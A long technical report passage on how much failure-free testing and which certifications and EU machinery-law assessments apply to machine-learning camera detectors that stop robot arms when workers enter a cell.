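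In the worst case calculated by Salako and Muhammad (2026), an assessor who slightly doubts that the trials are independent gains confidence from clean trials at first, then loses it, and eventually has none left. This can happen because a very long clean run may mean either that the detector is excellent or that conditions have been easy for a long time. For example, a cell that ran from April to September without a miss has not been tested in low winter sun.

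### Which hours count

Test hours are evidence only if the scenes resemble those in use. The overall miss rate is an average over kinds of scene:

misses per entry = Σ (share of entries of a kind × miss rate for that kind)

Suppose a detector never misses upright people but misses the worker in one of every 50,000 entries that involve bending. At two entries an hour, if 1% of the test entries involve bending, the miss rate is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within the limit for PL d. If the packers bend over in a fifth of their entries, the same detector's miss rate in use is 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only PL b.

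A robot cell gains no evidence from hours when nobody enters it, such as an unattended night shift. Somebody also has to find out about each miss. Salako and Muhammad point out in the same paper that this can be difficult for self-driving cars, because after a car brakes, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. It is simpler for a robot cell, because the worker was present whether or not the arm stopped.

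A detector behind a rated sensor can therefore collect evidence without endangering anyone. Whenever the sensor registers an object and the detector reports no person, software saves the images and an engineer checks them. A thousand cells running 4,000 hours a year each would reach 3 million hours in nine months. The cells would all need the same weights, prompt and threshold, and similar scenes, which is hard to achieve if the reason for using a zero-shot model is that every site is different. There would also be no record of a person both devices missed.

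### What prior evidence can save

The 3/T rule assumes the assessor knows nothing before the test. Bayesian statistics lets assessors include what they already believe as a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates. But few people could defend a complete distribution, and when a test produces no failures, the parts they filled in for convenience can determine the result.

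Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports, and the method then finds the least favourable prior that agrees with them. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed for self-driving cars, the main belief is a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The worst case puts all of that confidence exactly at ε and the rest just above the claimed limit p. After T hours without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

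C = θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)]

which gives a test time of

T = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues used miles instead of hours. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million. An assessor who is only 10% confident of that needs 476 million.

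The table applies the formula to PL d, with a goal of 10⁻⁸ per hour, a hundred times better than the limit.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Failure-free hours needed | Device-years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.75 million | 86 |
| 50% | 2.97 million | 340 |
| 10% | 5.19 million | 593 |
| None stated (3/T rule) | 3 million | 342 |

Strong prior evidence can thus cut the required testing by three quarters. But in the packing cell, the goal of 10⁻⁸ per hour allows only one missed entry in 200 million, and after results like those from the forest rescue test, it is hard to see what would make an assessor 90% confident that the detector meets it. Zhao and colleagues expect much of the prior confidence to come from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. A robot cell with such a subsystem already has a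 rated stop function, so it hardly needs a safety integrity claim for the detector.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that when trials may be correlated, an assessor who starts below a certain level of confidence will eventually lose confidence even if the results are good.

A single miss also adds far more hours to the required total under this method. Suppose the assessor in the 90% row believes that no detector can do better than 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. After one miss, the total rises from 0.75 million hours to about 10 million. Under the least favourable prior, a good detector now almost never fails, so a failure is strong evidence that the detector isn't good.

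Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper shows that the outcome depends on how the engineers record failures. In one example, a monitor fails for the first time after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log records the type of failure (a missed hazard or a false alarm), the monitor needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as if the log records only that it failed. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never fails in that way, no number of correct decisions is enough. The paper's target combines both types of error, whereas a stop function has a limit only on misses, so the numbers don't carry over directly. The practical advice to log missed people separately from needless stops still applies to the packing cell.

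Assessors can also ask a more modest question, namely how likely the next year is to pass without a miss if the last one did. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case answer. In the simplest case, θ is the prior confidence that the detector practically never misses anyone, the number of entries is large and the two periods are equally long. The chance is then at least

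2√θ / (1 + √θ)

The chance of a year without a miss is 97% if the assessor's prior confidence is 90%, 83% if it is 50%, and 48% if it is 10%. At the limit for PL d, a cell that runs 2,000 hours a year would have a 99.8% chance. To match that, the assessor would need a prior confidence of about 99.2%.

### New versions and new prompts

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* says that software changed after a dangerous failure is a new item for reliability purposes. For a zero-shot detector, new weights, a new prompt, an extra label and a different threshold are all such changes. Three million failure-free hours with the prompt "person" do not show how often the detector would miss somebody with the prompt "worker in a helmet". A supplier that releases a new version every six months would have to restart even the thousand-cell test before it finished.

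Tracking steady improvement does not make ultrareliability practical to demonstrate either. Butler and Finelli examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that remain after each correction. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued to ultrareliability, the last bug that had to be removed would take 340,000 years to appear. Retraining fits such a model even less well, because it can also add new misses.

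Conservative Bayesian inference can transfer part of the evidence from an old version of a system to a new one. Zhao and colleagues considered a car whose old version had driven the 69 million miles needed for the claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. With 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and with 80% it needs 170 million. A car assessed from scratch needs fewer miles than that, 69 million, because its assessor starts with 90% confidence that the car meets the goal.

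Evidence can also lose value when only the surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving, with 90% confidence that summer is no worse. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. The argument works because summer is easier, so a detector tested in summer would get no such credit for winter. If a detector's cell gained a second conveyor, its earlier tests would also get no such credit unless somebody showed that the new layout was no harder.

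### What IEC TS 62998-1 adds

IEC TS 62998-1 (2019), a technical specification for machinery sensors that protect people, addresses the failures that the hardware calculation leaves out. According to its introduction, the general functional safety standards give too little guidance on whether a sensor can detect the specified object under certain environmental conditions. The specification covers sensors that detect a body or part of one, and also sensors that classify people and distinguish them from other objects, so a camera that recognises people is within its scope. Sonair used the IEC TS 62998 series for its ultrasonic sensor.

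The 2026 draft of the next edition defines detection capability as the ability to detect within the limits of use that the manufacturer specifies. A loss of detection capability is an event in which the sensor does not detect within those limits. If the camera's manufacturer declares that it works for standing and bending people in ordinary work clothes, missing a worker who is bending down is such a loss. If the manufacturer declares only standing people, the same miss is outside the declared limits, and the builder has to address that risk some other way.

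The specification also covers dependability, the ability to perform as and when required. It limits how often environmental interference may cause a dangerous loss of detection in functions with frequent demands. If low sun blinds the camera for 20 minutes on each of 30 winter mornings, the camera is blind for ten hours a year, or 0.1% of the time. With two entries an hour, it would miss 20 entries a year, about 2,300 times the limit for PL d, so it has to detect the glare and stop the arm.

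Other clauses set minimum probabilities for a sensor's decisions and cap the performance class that two combined sensors can reach. For a learned detector, the hard part is the definition of detection as determining a physical property of an object. Sonair's test cylinder represents such a property, but there is still no equivalent for "person" in a camera image.

The 2026 draft turns the technical specification into a full international standard. IEC circulated it on 6 February and closed the vote on 1 May, and a Slovenian catalogue lists publication for September 2027. The draft applies whenever sensors protect people, while the 2019 edition applies only where standards for particular kinds of sensor are missing or incomplete.

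The draft lists six technical changes:

- requirements on harmful radiation from the sensors themselves
- requirements on hazards from security vulnerabilities
- a "practical use" option in the clause on the required performance class
- a clarification of how other objects in the scene affect detection
- an explanation of how the standard relates to functional safety and product standards
- rules for making and using models throughout the sensor's life.

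None of the six changes is specifically about machine learning. The "models" in the last one are simulations and descriptions of the sensor, not trained networks. The fourth change is the most relevant to the packing cell, where boxes and pallets surround the worker.

Both editions leave out "proven in use", IEC 61508's route for accepting past operation as evidence. A supplier with 3 million failure-free hours from a thousand cells would have to argue its case directly under IEC 61508.

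### Whether people and light curtains could pass

No human supervisor could pass a test of 3 million hours. IADC's *Random Failure*, from a drilling industry lexicon, quotes an ISO definition that lists lack of attention, stress and tiredness among the causes of random failure, alongside hardware wear. If a machine's only protection is a supervisor with a stop button who misses one entry in 1,000, a detector that misses fewer would be an improvement. Showing that it does takes only about 3,000 entries without a miss, or 1,500 hours at two entries an hour.

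This is a good argument for installing a detector at such a machine, but it supports a claim 2,000 times weaker than PL d. Proving that a machine matches people is also easy only where people do badly. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per hundred million miles, so a self-driving car needs to drive 275 million miles to show that it matches them.

Human lapses in different plants are also independent, but a detector that can't recognise a kneeling worker has the same weakness in every cell that uses it. The worker's own alertness will prevent some injuries too, but the risk assessment has already considered whether people can get out of the arm's way, so the builder can't count that again.

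Sceptics who demand 3 million hours (342 years) of operation from a learned detector seem to apply a double standard, because existing safeguards don't have to meet that requirement. A light curtain's PFH is calculated from the failure rates of its parts. Assessors accept the software in a fail-safe controller on the basis of specifications, reviews and tests, without a measured failure rate, even though Butler and Finelli's argument applies to conventional software of this kind.

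Unlike the controller's program, the detector has no written specification to be reviewed against, so the evidence for its safety has to come from measurement. An assessor could still treat the detector like other software and judge how carefully its makers developed and tested it. A detector might well earn a SIL that way, but the rating would be for systematic capability, as with Sonair's sensor. A buyer who read "SIL 2" as fewer than one missed person in a million hours would be relying on a figure that nobody had measured.

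## How European machinery law treats learned safety components

A manufacturer that sells a robot cell in the European Union must show that the cell complies with European machinery law, and a performance level is only part of the evidence. From 20 January 2027, that law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. The manufacturer must meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III, carry out a conformity assessment and attach the CE mark. Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but a few categories require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Whether a zero-shot detector with frozen weights belongs to one of those categories depends on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", which the regulation does not define.

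### Software as a safety component

Under the regulation, software can itself be a safety component. It qualifies if its maker intends it for a safety function and sells it separately, if its failure would endanger people, and if the machine could run without it. A camera unit that detects people and sends a stop signal fits this description. The downloadable weights of an open-vocabulary detector probably don't, because their supplier offers them for finding objects in general. The company that builds them into a stop function gives them their safety purpose and is responsible for the result. A plant that builds a cell for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

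Annex I lists the categories that need stricter assessment. Item 5 of Part A covers safety components that perform safety functions "using machine learning approaches" and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Item 6 covers machinery with such a system built in, if the system has not been sold separately. Item 5 is therefore the one to check for a finished detection device, and item 6 for a detector that the packing cell's builder assembles from downloaded weights.

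| Place in Annex I | Examples | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Part A | Vehicle lifts; self-evolving safety systems | Always a notified body |
| Part B | Devices that detect people; logic units for safety functions | The manufacturer alone if harmonised standards for the category cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
| Not listed | An ordinary robot cell | The manufacturer alone |

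A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

### The case for including frozen models

Most learned models stop changing before they go into service. Pierrick Balaire of the testing company Intertek acknowledges in *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) that the regulation gives no technical definition of "self-evolving", but concludes that it probably covers these frozen models. Balaire takes the term to describe a capability rather than when learning happens. He argues that training shaped the model's behaviour, that the model responds to patterns nobody programmed, and that freezing its weights makes it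 no easier to predict. The article lists pre-trained neural networks and transfer learning from foundation models among the covered systems, so under this interpretation a frozen zero-shot detector would need assessment by a notified body.

Intertek sells assessment services for machinery and AI, so it would gain from a wide scope, and Balaire refers to expert interpretations without naming any. But the regulation's criteria for Part A give the argument some support. A category with a serious inherent risk belongs there if, for instance, harmonised standards are lacking or existing risk assessment methods leave uncertainty about a new technology. Both seem true of a frozen person detector. Freezing the weights prevents the model from getting worse in service, but it doesn't help the builder list the scenes in which the model will miss somebody.

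EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, describes the regulation as covering AI modules "using learning techniques" and leaves out the word "self-evolving". This wording is closer to Balaire's view, though a summary on an agency's website carries little legal weight.

The wording is the main obstacle to reading "self-evolving behaviour" as covering every trained model. On that reading, the term would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches", and lawyers usually assume that each word in a law has a purpose. Balaire gives the example of a fixed network that recognises new patterns, but this is generalisation, which does not change the network.

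### The case for excluding them

On the narrow reading, a system is self-evolving only if it keeps learning in service. Annex III supports this reading because it requires manufacturers to assess hazards they can foresee at the time of sale from "an intended evolution" of the machine's self-evolving behaviour. An evolution that comes after sale has to happen in service, when a frozen model does not evolve. Manufacturers of self-evolving machines must also ensure that someone can correct the machine at all times, which makes most sense if its behaviour can drift.

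On the narrow reading, however, items 5 and 6 would cover almost no product that anyone could lawfully sell. Annex III also forbids changes to settings or rules, whether by the machine or by its operators, if they could lead to a hazardous situation, and it explicitly mentions the "learning phase". A person detector that retrained itself on the factory floor could hardly comply, because any update might make it miss someone it used to find. An exception might be a system whose learning can only make it more cautious, such as one that can enlarge a stop zone but never shrink it.

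Although the narrow reading fits the wording somewhat better, the broad reading fits the purpose of Part A. Text prompts make little difference under either reading. A new prompt changes what the detector finds, but a person types it, so the system has not evolved by itself. Both readings cover software that the builder adds to adapt the model to new lighting while the cell is running.

### Bought and home-made detectors

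The dispute over whether a device is self-evolving matters less when a supplier sells the device, because even one that is not self-evolving falls under item 15 of Part B, "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". Its manufacturer can avoid using a notified body only by applying harmonised standards that are specific to such devices and cover every relevant requirement.

Existing standards do not seem to cover all the requirements for learned detectors. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, describe a nearly finished review of about 670 standards. The Commission planned to carry many of them over to the new regulation, but with restrictions where they fall short of new requirements such as AI safety. If the standards leave a gap, Part B products need a notified body. The draft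 specification TS 22440 can't fill that gap because it is not a harmonised standard. A supplier of learned person detectors will therefore very probably need a notified body in January 2027 under either Part A or Part B. Once suitable standards exist, the supplier could assess the device without a notified body under Part B, but not under Part A.

The readings differ much more when the cell's builder assembles the detector. Item 15 covers devices that are products in their own right, which excludes a detector that nobody has sold separately. Part B has no counterpart to item 6 for built-in systems. An ordinary robot cell is not in Annex I either, so the narrow reading seems to let the builder alone assess the whole cell, even without a harmonised standard for the learned part.

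| Detector | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Device bought from a supplier | Notified body | Notified body until harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement |
| Detector assembled by the cell's builder | Notified body, for the detector only | Builder alone |

This is a strange result, because a specialist supplier would face an outside check and a builder with a downloaded model would not. Zero-shot models are easy to set up, which makes home-made detectors more likely. If the narrow reading is wrong, a builder who relied on it will have sold the cell without a mandatory assessment, and national authorities can demand a correction or have the cell withdrawn. Until somebody settles the dispute, it is safer to treat the detector as an item 6 system.

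The duties can also pass to the customer. A plant becomes the manufacturer if it makes a change that the original manufacturer did not plan, the change increases a risk, and the fix is a new protective device that requires changes to the safety controls. For example, a plant might install a newer version of the model, discover that it misses kneeling workers, and wire in a laser scanner to protect them. It would then have to carry out the conformity assessment itself.

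### What the notified bodies agreed

Notified bodies for machinery publish common answers to questions about their work. Two answers in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) concern self-evolving systems. The bodies' committee approved them in June 2025, and the Commission's expert group endorsed them on 7 November 2025. They are general guidance, and neither explains what "self-evolving" means.

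One answer, which stays close to the wording of item 6, is that the notified body assesses only the embedded system of an item 6 machine. In the packing cell, it would examine the camera, computer, model and stop logic, and the builder alone would assess the arm, gripper and fence.

That keeps the cost down, but the size of the stop zone depends on both the detector's delay and the arm's braking time, which are now assessed separately. Suppose the notified body approves the detector and the builder later fits a heavier gripper, which adds 0.2 seconds to the braking time. A worker covers another 0.32 metres in that time, so the old stop zone is too small even though the detector hasn't changed. A useful certificate would therefore state the detector's worst-case response time and declared operating conditions, so the builder can check the rest of the cell against them.

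The other answer concerns the notified body's qualifications. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own system of notified bodies, and in 2025 a self-evolving safety component would have come under both the AI Act and machinery law. The machinery bodies agreed that they could check the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems without becoming full notified bodies under that Act, if they met some of its rules on independence and competence. They took this wording from Article 43(3) of the AI Act.

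### What changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery on 27 July 2026. Lawmakers moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the Act's list of product laws, because the AI Act and machinery law might overlap. Manufacturers of Section A products must follow the high-risk requirements directly, while only a few of the Act's provisions apply to Section B products, including the rule that classifies systems as high-risk.

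In return, the Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which it adopts under powers granted by the Parliament and the Council. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, along with its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a separate request to the standards bodies is also planned.

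A detector will come under these requirements if it is high-risk, meaning it is a safety component and the law requires a third-party assessment of the product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written in May before machinery moved, give an example of a safety component that could come from the packing cell: a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a stop or a lower speed to prevent injury.

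The draft also counts false negatives as failures. A component whose failure endangers people is a safety component, whatever its supplier calls it, and the July amendment keeps that principle. A "production aid" that mutes a sensor or lifts a speed limit would therefore be a safety component. A detector that only adds stops to those triggered by a rated sensor might not be one, unless its maker presents it as a safety measure.

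The Commission's draft treats products in both parts of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I as high-risk, even where the manufacturer may assess them without a third party. A bought detection device would therefore come under the new requirements on either reading of "self-evolving". On the narrow reading, an in-house detector in an unlisted cell would not, because the law would not require a third party to assess the cell. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

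The data requirements will probably be the hardest for a zero-shot model to meet. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must use training, validation and testing data that meet quality criteria. If the Commission carries this requirement over unchanged, the builder of the packing cell will have to vouch for the quality of pretraining images it cannot inspect. The AI Act also requires many model suppliers to agree in writing with the maker of a high-risk system on the information and technical access they will provide. The Commission does not have to carry over that duty, so a machine builder may have to negotiate for this help.

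### What applies until August 2028

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, call the period before the delegated acts a two-year limbo. They imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes and never engages. The driver and safety representative would have no record to help them find out why.

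The amendment that moved machinery to Section B also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for all Annex I products to 2 August 2028, so the move itself did not lengthen the wait. But the critics are right that protection now depends on further action by the Commission. If the delegated acts are late, machinery will have no equivalent rules, whereas the AI Act will apply to Section A products automatically. The Parliament or the Council can also block a delegated act within two months, which either can extend to four.

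In the meantime, a learned component still has to meet the existing Annex III from 20 January 2027. For the control system of the packing cell, the relevant requirements include these:

- Faults in the hardware or logic, and errors in the logic, must not lead to hazardous situations.
- The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard.
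- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration.
- Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command.

The rules on settings and configuration very likely cover the detector's prompt, label list and threshold. If someone in production adds "stack of boxes" to the labels, the machine should at least keep evidence of the change, and should prevent the change if it could make the detector miss a worker.

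Under Annex III, a manufacturer that cannot fully meet an objective with the state of the art must come as close to it as possible. Without this allowance, the ban on dangerous errors in the logic, taken literally, might exclude any detector that ever misses a person. The allowance helps the maker of an excavator more than the builder of the packing cell, since certified sensors that work without recognising people can already guard such a cell.

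Whether the regulation requires the record that Ståhl and Romani miss depends partly on how the disputed phrase is read. Manufacturers must enable self-evolving machines that work with varying levels of autonomy to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. On the narrow reading, this duty does not cover a frozen detector, which needs only a five-year log of interventions and of safety software uploaded after the sale. Both records serve solely to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the regulation gives the forklift driver no right to see them.

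Standards offer only limited help during this period. Until machinery standards on AI exist, manufacturers can follow the AI Act's harmonised standards, and authorities will presume that their products meet Annex III's requirements for high-risk AI. But the Commission has yet to add those requirements, so the presumption may have little to apply to at first. Ståhl and Romani similarly argue that standards cannot create protections missing from the law. General AI standards also would not allow manufacturers to self-assess under Part B, because they are not specific to devices that detect people.

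A certificate issued under the old directive stays valid until its expiry date, but the product must meet any new requirements that apply to it. The European Commission's expert group expects notified bodies to issue supplementary certificates that cover only AI safety, cybersecurity or both.

### Whether machinery bodies can still check AI Act requirements

The July amendment also rewrote Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the basis for the notified bodies' position on qualifications. Bodies notified under Section A laws now have the power to check the Act's high-risk requirements, and they must apply for full AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. Machinery is no longer in Section A, and the new list of codes for AI Act bodies has no machinery code. The machinery bodies therefore seem to have lost their legal basis for claiming this power. Their position was still on the co-ordination group's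 list in May 2026, two months before the amendment.

A notified body that assesses machinery does not need designation under the AI Act, because the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. When delegated acts add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, these bodies will check them along with the annex's other requirements.

The competence condition, which the notified bodies had also borrowed from the AI Act, may disappear. The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to have staff with technical knowledge and sufficient experience for each kind of product it assesses, but its competence rules do not mention AI. The national authorities that approve these bodies will have to decide how much experience with learned perception is sufficient.

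### The official guide

The Commission is preparing a guide to the Machinery Regulation, and one drafting subgroup is responsible for AI safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group endorsed the first four chapters on 5 November 2026, which cover protection against corruption of control systems, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. It did not endorse the text on AI safety functions because the editorial group had not fully approved it. This had not changed by 11 November, ten weeks before the regulation applies, although the Commission had planned to publish the whole guide by the end of the year.

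An agreed text would help builders and notified bodies act consistently, but it would not bind a court. At the expert group's April meeting, member states warned, while discussing seat belts, that courts would follow the regulation rather than the guide. The Commission could do more by using its power to amend Annex I. If it added a category for all safety functions that rely on machine learning, whether or not they keep learning in service, builders would no longer have to work out what "self-evolving" means.

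## What assessors have certified and inspected so far

Buyers of conventional safety sensors can usually read what an assessor confirmed about them. exida's certificate for Sonair's ultrasonic sensor gives the performance level, category and failure rates, and sets a surveillance audit for January 2027. A TÜV certificate published by the German sensor maker Leuze also lists conditions of validity, including how the user must position and install the sensor.

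Much less public information exists on learned person detectors. An assessor can examine a detector's electronics, its development process, or how often it detects people, and a certificate for one of these does not cover the others.

### Invanta's SIL 1 camera

The Czech company Invanta makes the boldest claim. Its *Safer industry thanks to AI* (1 April 2025) announces a SIL 1 certificate under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508, for a camera sensor called NeuraSafe. According to Brno Region, the sensor contains a camera and a computing unit that runs a neural network. Technický týdeník, a Czech trade weekly, describes NeuraSafe as a replacement for fences. A robot slows down when somebody enters an orange zone and stops when they enter a red one. NeuraSafe does the same job as the detector in the packing cell, and its safety claim depends on the learned detector itself.

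Invanta's announcement does not name the certifier. Technický týdeník says only "TÜV", a name that several independent companies share. Neither account gives a PFH, a miss rate or the declared operating conditions, or says whether the assessor tested detection. The assessor may have accepted a measured miss rate within written limits, or may have judged only the electronics and how carefully the software was developed, as assessors do with conventional controllers. A buyer would need the certificate and the report behind it to find out.

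Supporting a claim at this level with measurements would take about 300,000 hours without a miss, which is hard but conceivable. Invanta had sold more than 70 units of an earlier product, NeuraSmart, by the time of the Czech article. Seventy cameras running nonstop would collect that many hours in about six months, but the hours would count only if somebody checked every entry and the scenes were comparable. Neither account mentions such a record.

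SIL 1 is also too low for the packing cell, which needs PL d, the equivalent of SIL 2. It could be enough for an arm slow enough to step away from, which needs PL c. But SIL 1 covers both PL b and PL c, so the builder would still need the actual PFH to tell which one the system meets. Technický týdeník lists robot arms that handle heavy loads as a typical use. With such an arm, the builder should do the risk assessment before removing the fence. Invanta says it is working on higher SILs.

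The builder would also need a guaranteed response time. Invanta says the sensor reacts "within milliseconds", but the builder cannot calculate a stop zone from that.

The Czech article fairly points out, though, that technicians sometimes bridge the lock on a fence gate, and that somebody may lock the gate without noticing a colleague inside. A camera watching the whole cell can prevent a restart in the second case if the model recognises the colleague.

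### BG BAU's test of the LUIS EDGE AI camera

The public record on the LUIS EDGE AI camera's detection is clear because the test principle is available to anyone. According to LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI camera officially GS-certified*, BG BAU, the German accident insurer for the construction industry, tested the camera under principles GS-BAU-70 and GS-BAU-71, and it passed on 27 March 2025.

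GS-BAU-70 covers assistance systems on stationary and mobile machines. The edition in force at the time was *Grundsätze für die Prüfung und Zertifizierung von sicherheitsrelevanten Assistenzsystemen an Maschinen* (2022), by DGUV Test, the testing bodies of the German accident insurers. It sorts these systems into five classes. The last column adds examples from the packing cell.

| Class | What the system does | PL or SIL required? | Example in the packing cell |
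|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shows information | No | A screen shows the operator the floor |
| B | Warns | No | A buzzer sounds when the detector finds somebody |
| C | Intervenes, but does not count towards the required risk reduction | No, but the tester considers functional safety | The detector stops the arm before the rated sensor has to |
| D | Intervenes and counts towards the required risk reduction | The full functional safety standards apply | The detector's slowdown justifies a smaller stop zone |
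| E | Runs automatically, and the user cannot override it | Outside the principle | The cell runs without any means of overriding it |

According to LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI® CAMERA*, the LUIS camera alerts the driver, which puts it in class B. Systems in classes A to C must detect and signal their own failures but need no PL or SIL, and the user keeps full responsibility. LUIS Technology overstates the result when it says the test confirms compliance with "the highest safety standards", because the test does not require even the lowest PL or SIL.

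DGUV Test's *Grundsätze für die Prüfung von Personenerkennungssystemen für Erdbaumaschinen* (GS-BAU-71, 2023) sets out the detection test for earth-moving machines. This edition was in force when BG BAU tested the camera. The machine stands still on flat ground in light of 50 to 80,000 lux, with no rain, dust, fog or smoke. The tester covers the sensor, places a person in 1 of at least 30 positions and uncovers the sensor. The person is between 1.5 and 1.9 metres tall and wears everyday clothes, once with a high-visibility vest and helmet and once without. The camera has to detect the person and give a warning every time.

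| Part of the test | Positions | Stances at each position | Trials with and without the vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in full view, closest positions | 3 | 3, all standing | 18 |
| Person in full view, other positions | 17 | 2 drawn at random from 3 standing and 3 kneeling | 68 |
| Person one-third hidden behind a post or screen | 10 | 3, all standing | 60 |
| Cylinder about as tall as a barrel | 10 | None | 20 |

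The cylinder is there to test for false alarms, so the camera must not report it as a person, even with the vest on it. The ultrasonic sensor, by contrast, had to detect Sonair's corduroy cylinder.

If the tester repeats every stance with and without the vest, the person appears in at least 146 trials. Even if these were a random sample of real use, 146 successes would only show, with 95% confidence, that the camera misses fewer than about one person in 50. A camera that missed one in 200 would pass nearly half the time. About 34 of the trials would involve kneeling, so the miss rate for kneeling people could still be as high as 8%. The test is sensible for a device that warns a driver, but in the packing cell, PL d allows only one miss in two million entries.

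The test also leaves out people who are bending over, sitting or lying on the ground, though some advertising suggests wider coverage. BG BAU, whose subsidies require a GS-BAU-71 test, describes AI cameras that recognise people in every posture, and Brigade Electronics' *GS-BAU-71*, a page for another maker's camera kits, makes the same claim.

The time limit is also lenient, allowing up to 300 milliseconds for detection. The tester may take the detection time from the manufacturer's documents, as long as the warning comes without a noticeable delay. A machine reversing at ten kilometres an hour travels 0.8 metres in 300 milliseconds, before the driver has begun to react.

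Since February 2026, DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) has extended the principle to other mobile machines, such as those used in farming, and it now excludes only heavy rain, not all rain. It also adds tests with people partly hidden behind horizontal obstacles, and spot checks in artificial light and at different mounting heights. Two of its new requirements would suit an open-vocabulary detector well. The user must be able to see which software version is active, and to switch off recognition of anything other than people, such as animals or vehicles. The second requirement would let a user remove the competing label "stack of boxes".

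If a manufacturer changes parts of a product that has already passed, the testers examine only those changes. This works for a new bracket or cable, but a retrained model should go through all the detection trials again.

### Assistance cameras and a claim to be the first safe one

LUIS also sells a separate camera, the LUIS SAFE EDGE AI, which LUIS Technology's *Safe AI made possible* calls "the first safe AI camera". The claim rests on the camera's design, in which a safety controller monitors the video signal and the AI while the camera runs. The company describes this architecture as certifiable under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. LUIS Technology's *World innovation* also lists dirt detection, communication at ASIL B (the second-lowest of four automotive safety grades), and options for controlling a vehicle's brakes.

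Neither page lists a certificate or an assessor, and "certifiable" means only that somebody could certify the design. The features are useful, since a dirt detector can report a blocked lens and the controller can detect that the software has hung. But such a controller would not detect a miss by a model running normally on working hardware. The older of the two descriptions, "First AI camera with safety features", is more accurate.

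The German company SICK makes no such safety claim for its Visionary AI-Assist, which combines a stereo camera with software that classifies people and issues warnings on mobile machines (Vollmuth, *Prevent Accidents With AI-Supported Sensor Solution*). The standards listed for it cover electromagnetic interference and protection against dust and water, and no PL or SIL is listed. SICK's safety-rated camera, the safeVisionary2, measures distances instead of recognising people.

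| Product | Assessor | Standard and level | Published conditions | Did the assessor test detection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuraSafe | "TÜV", company not named | EN 61508, SIL 1 | None found | Not stated |
| LUIS EDGE AI | BG BAU | GS-BAU-70 and 71, no PL or SIL | Those of the test: 50 to 80,000 lux, dry and clear air, machine at rest | Yes |
| LUIS SAFE EDGE AI | None named | Design refers to ISO 26262, no certificate named | None found | No test named |
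| Visionary AI-Assist | None named | Interference and ruggedness standards, no PL or SIL | −40 to 55 °C, outdoor use | No test named |

### NVIDIA's inspection lab

The chip maker NVIDIA sells computers and software for robots under the name Halos, and runs a lab that inspects products built with them. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* describes the process. The lab gives the customer its checklists at a first meeting and then carries out a series of audits, each ending with a list of open points. Its reviewers check hardware and software designs and their supporting documents against safety standards and NVIDIA's own manuals. Finally, the lab issues a report and an inspection certificate.

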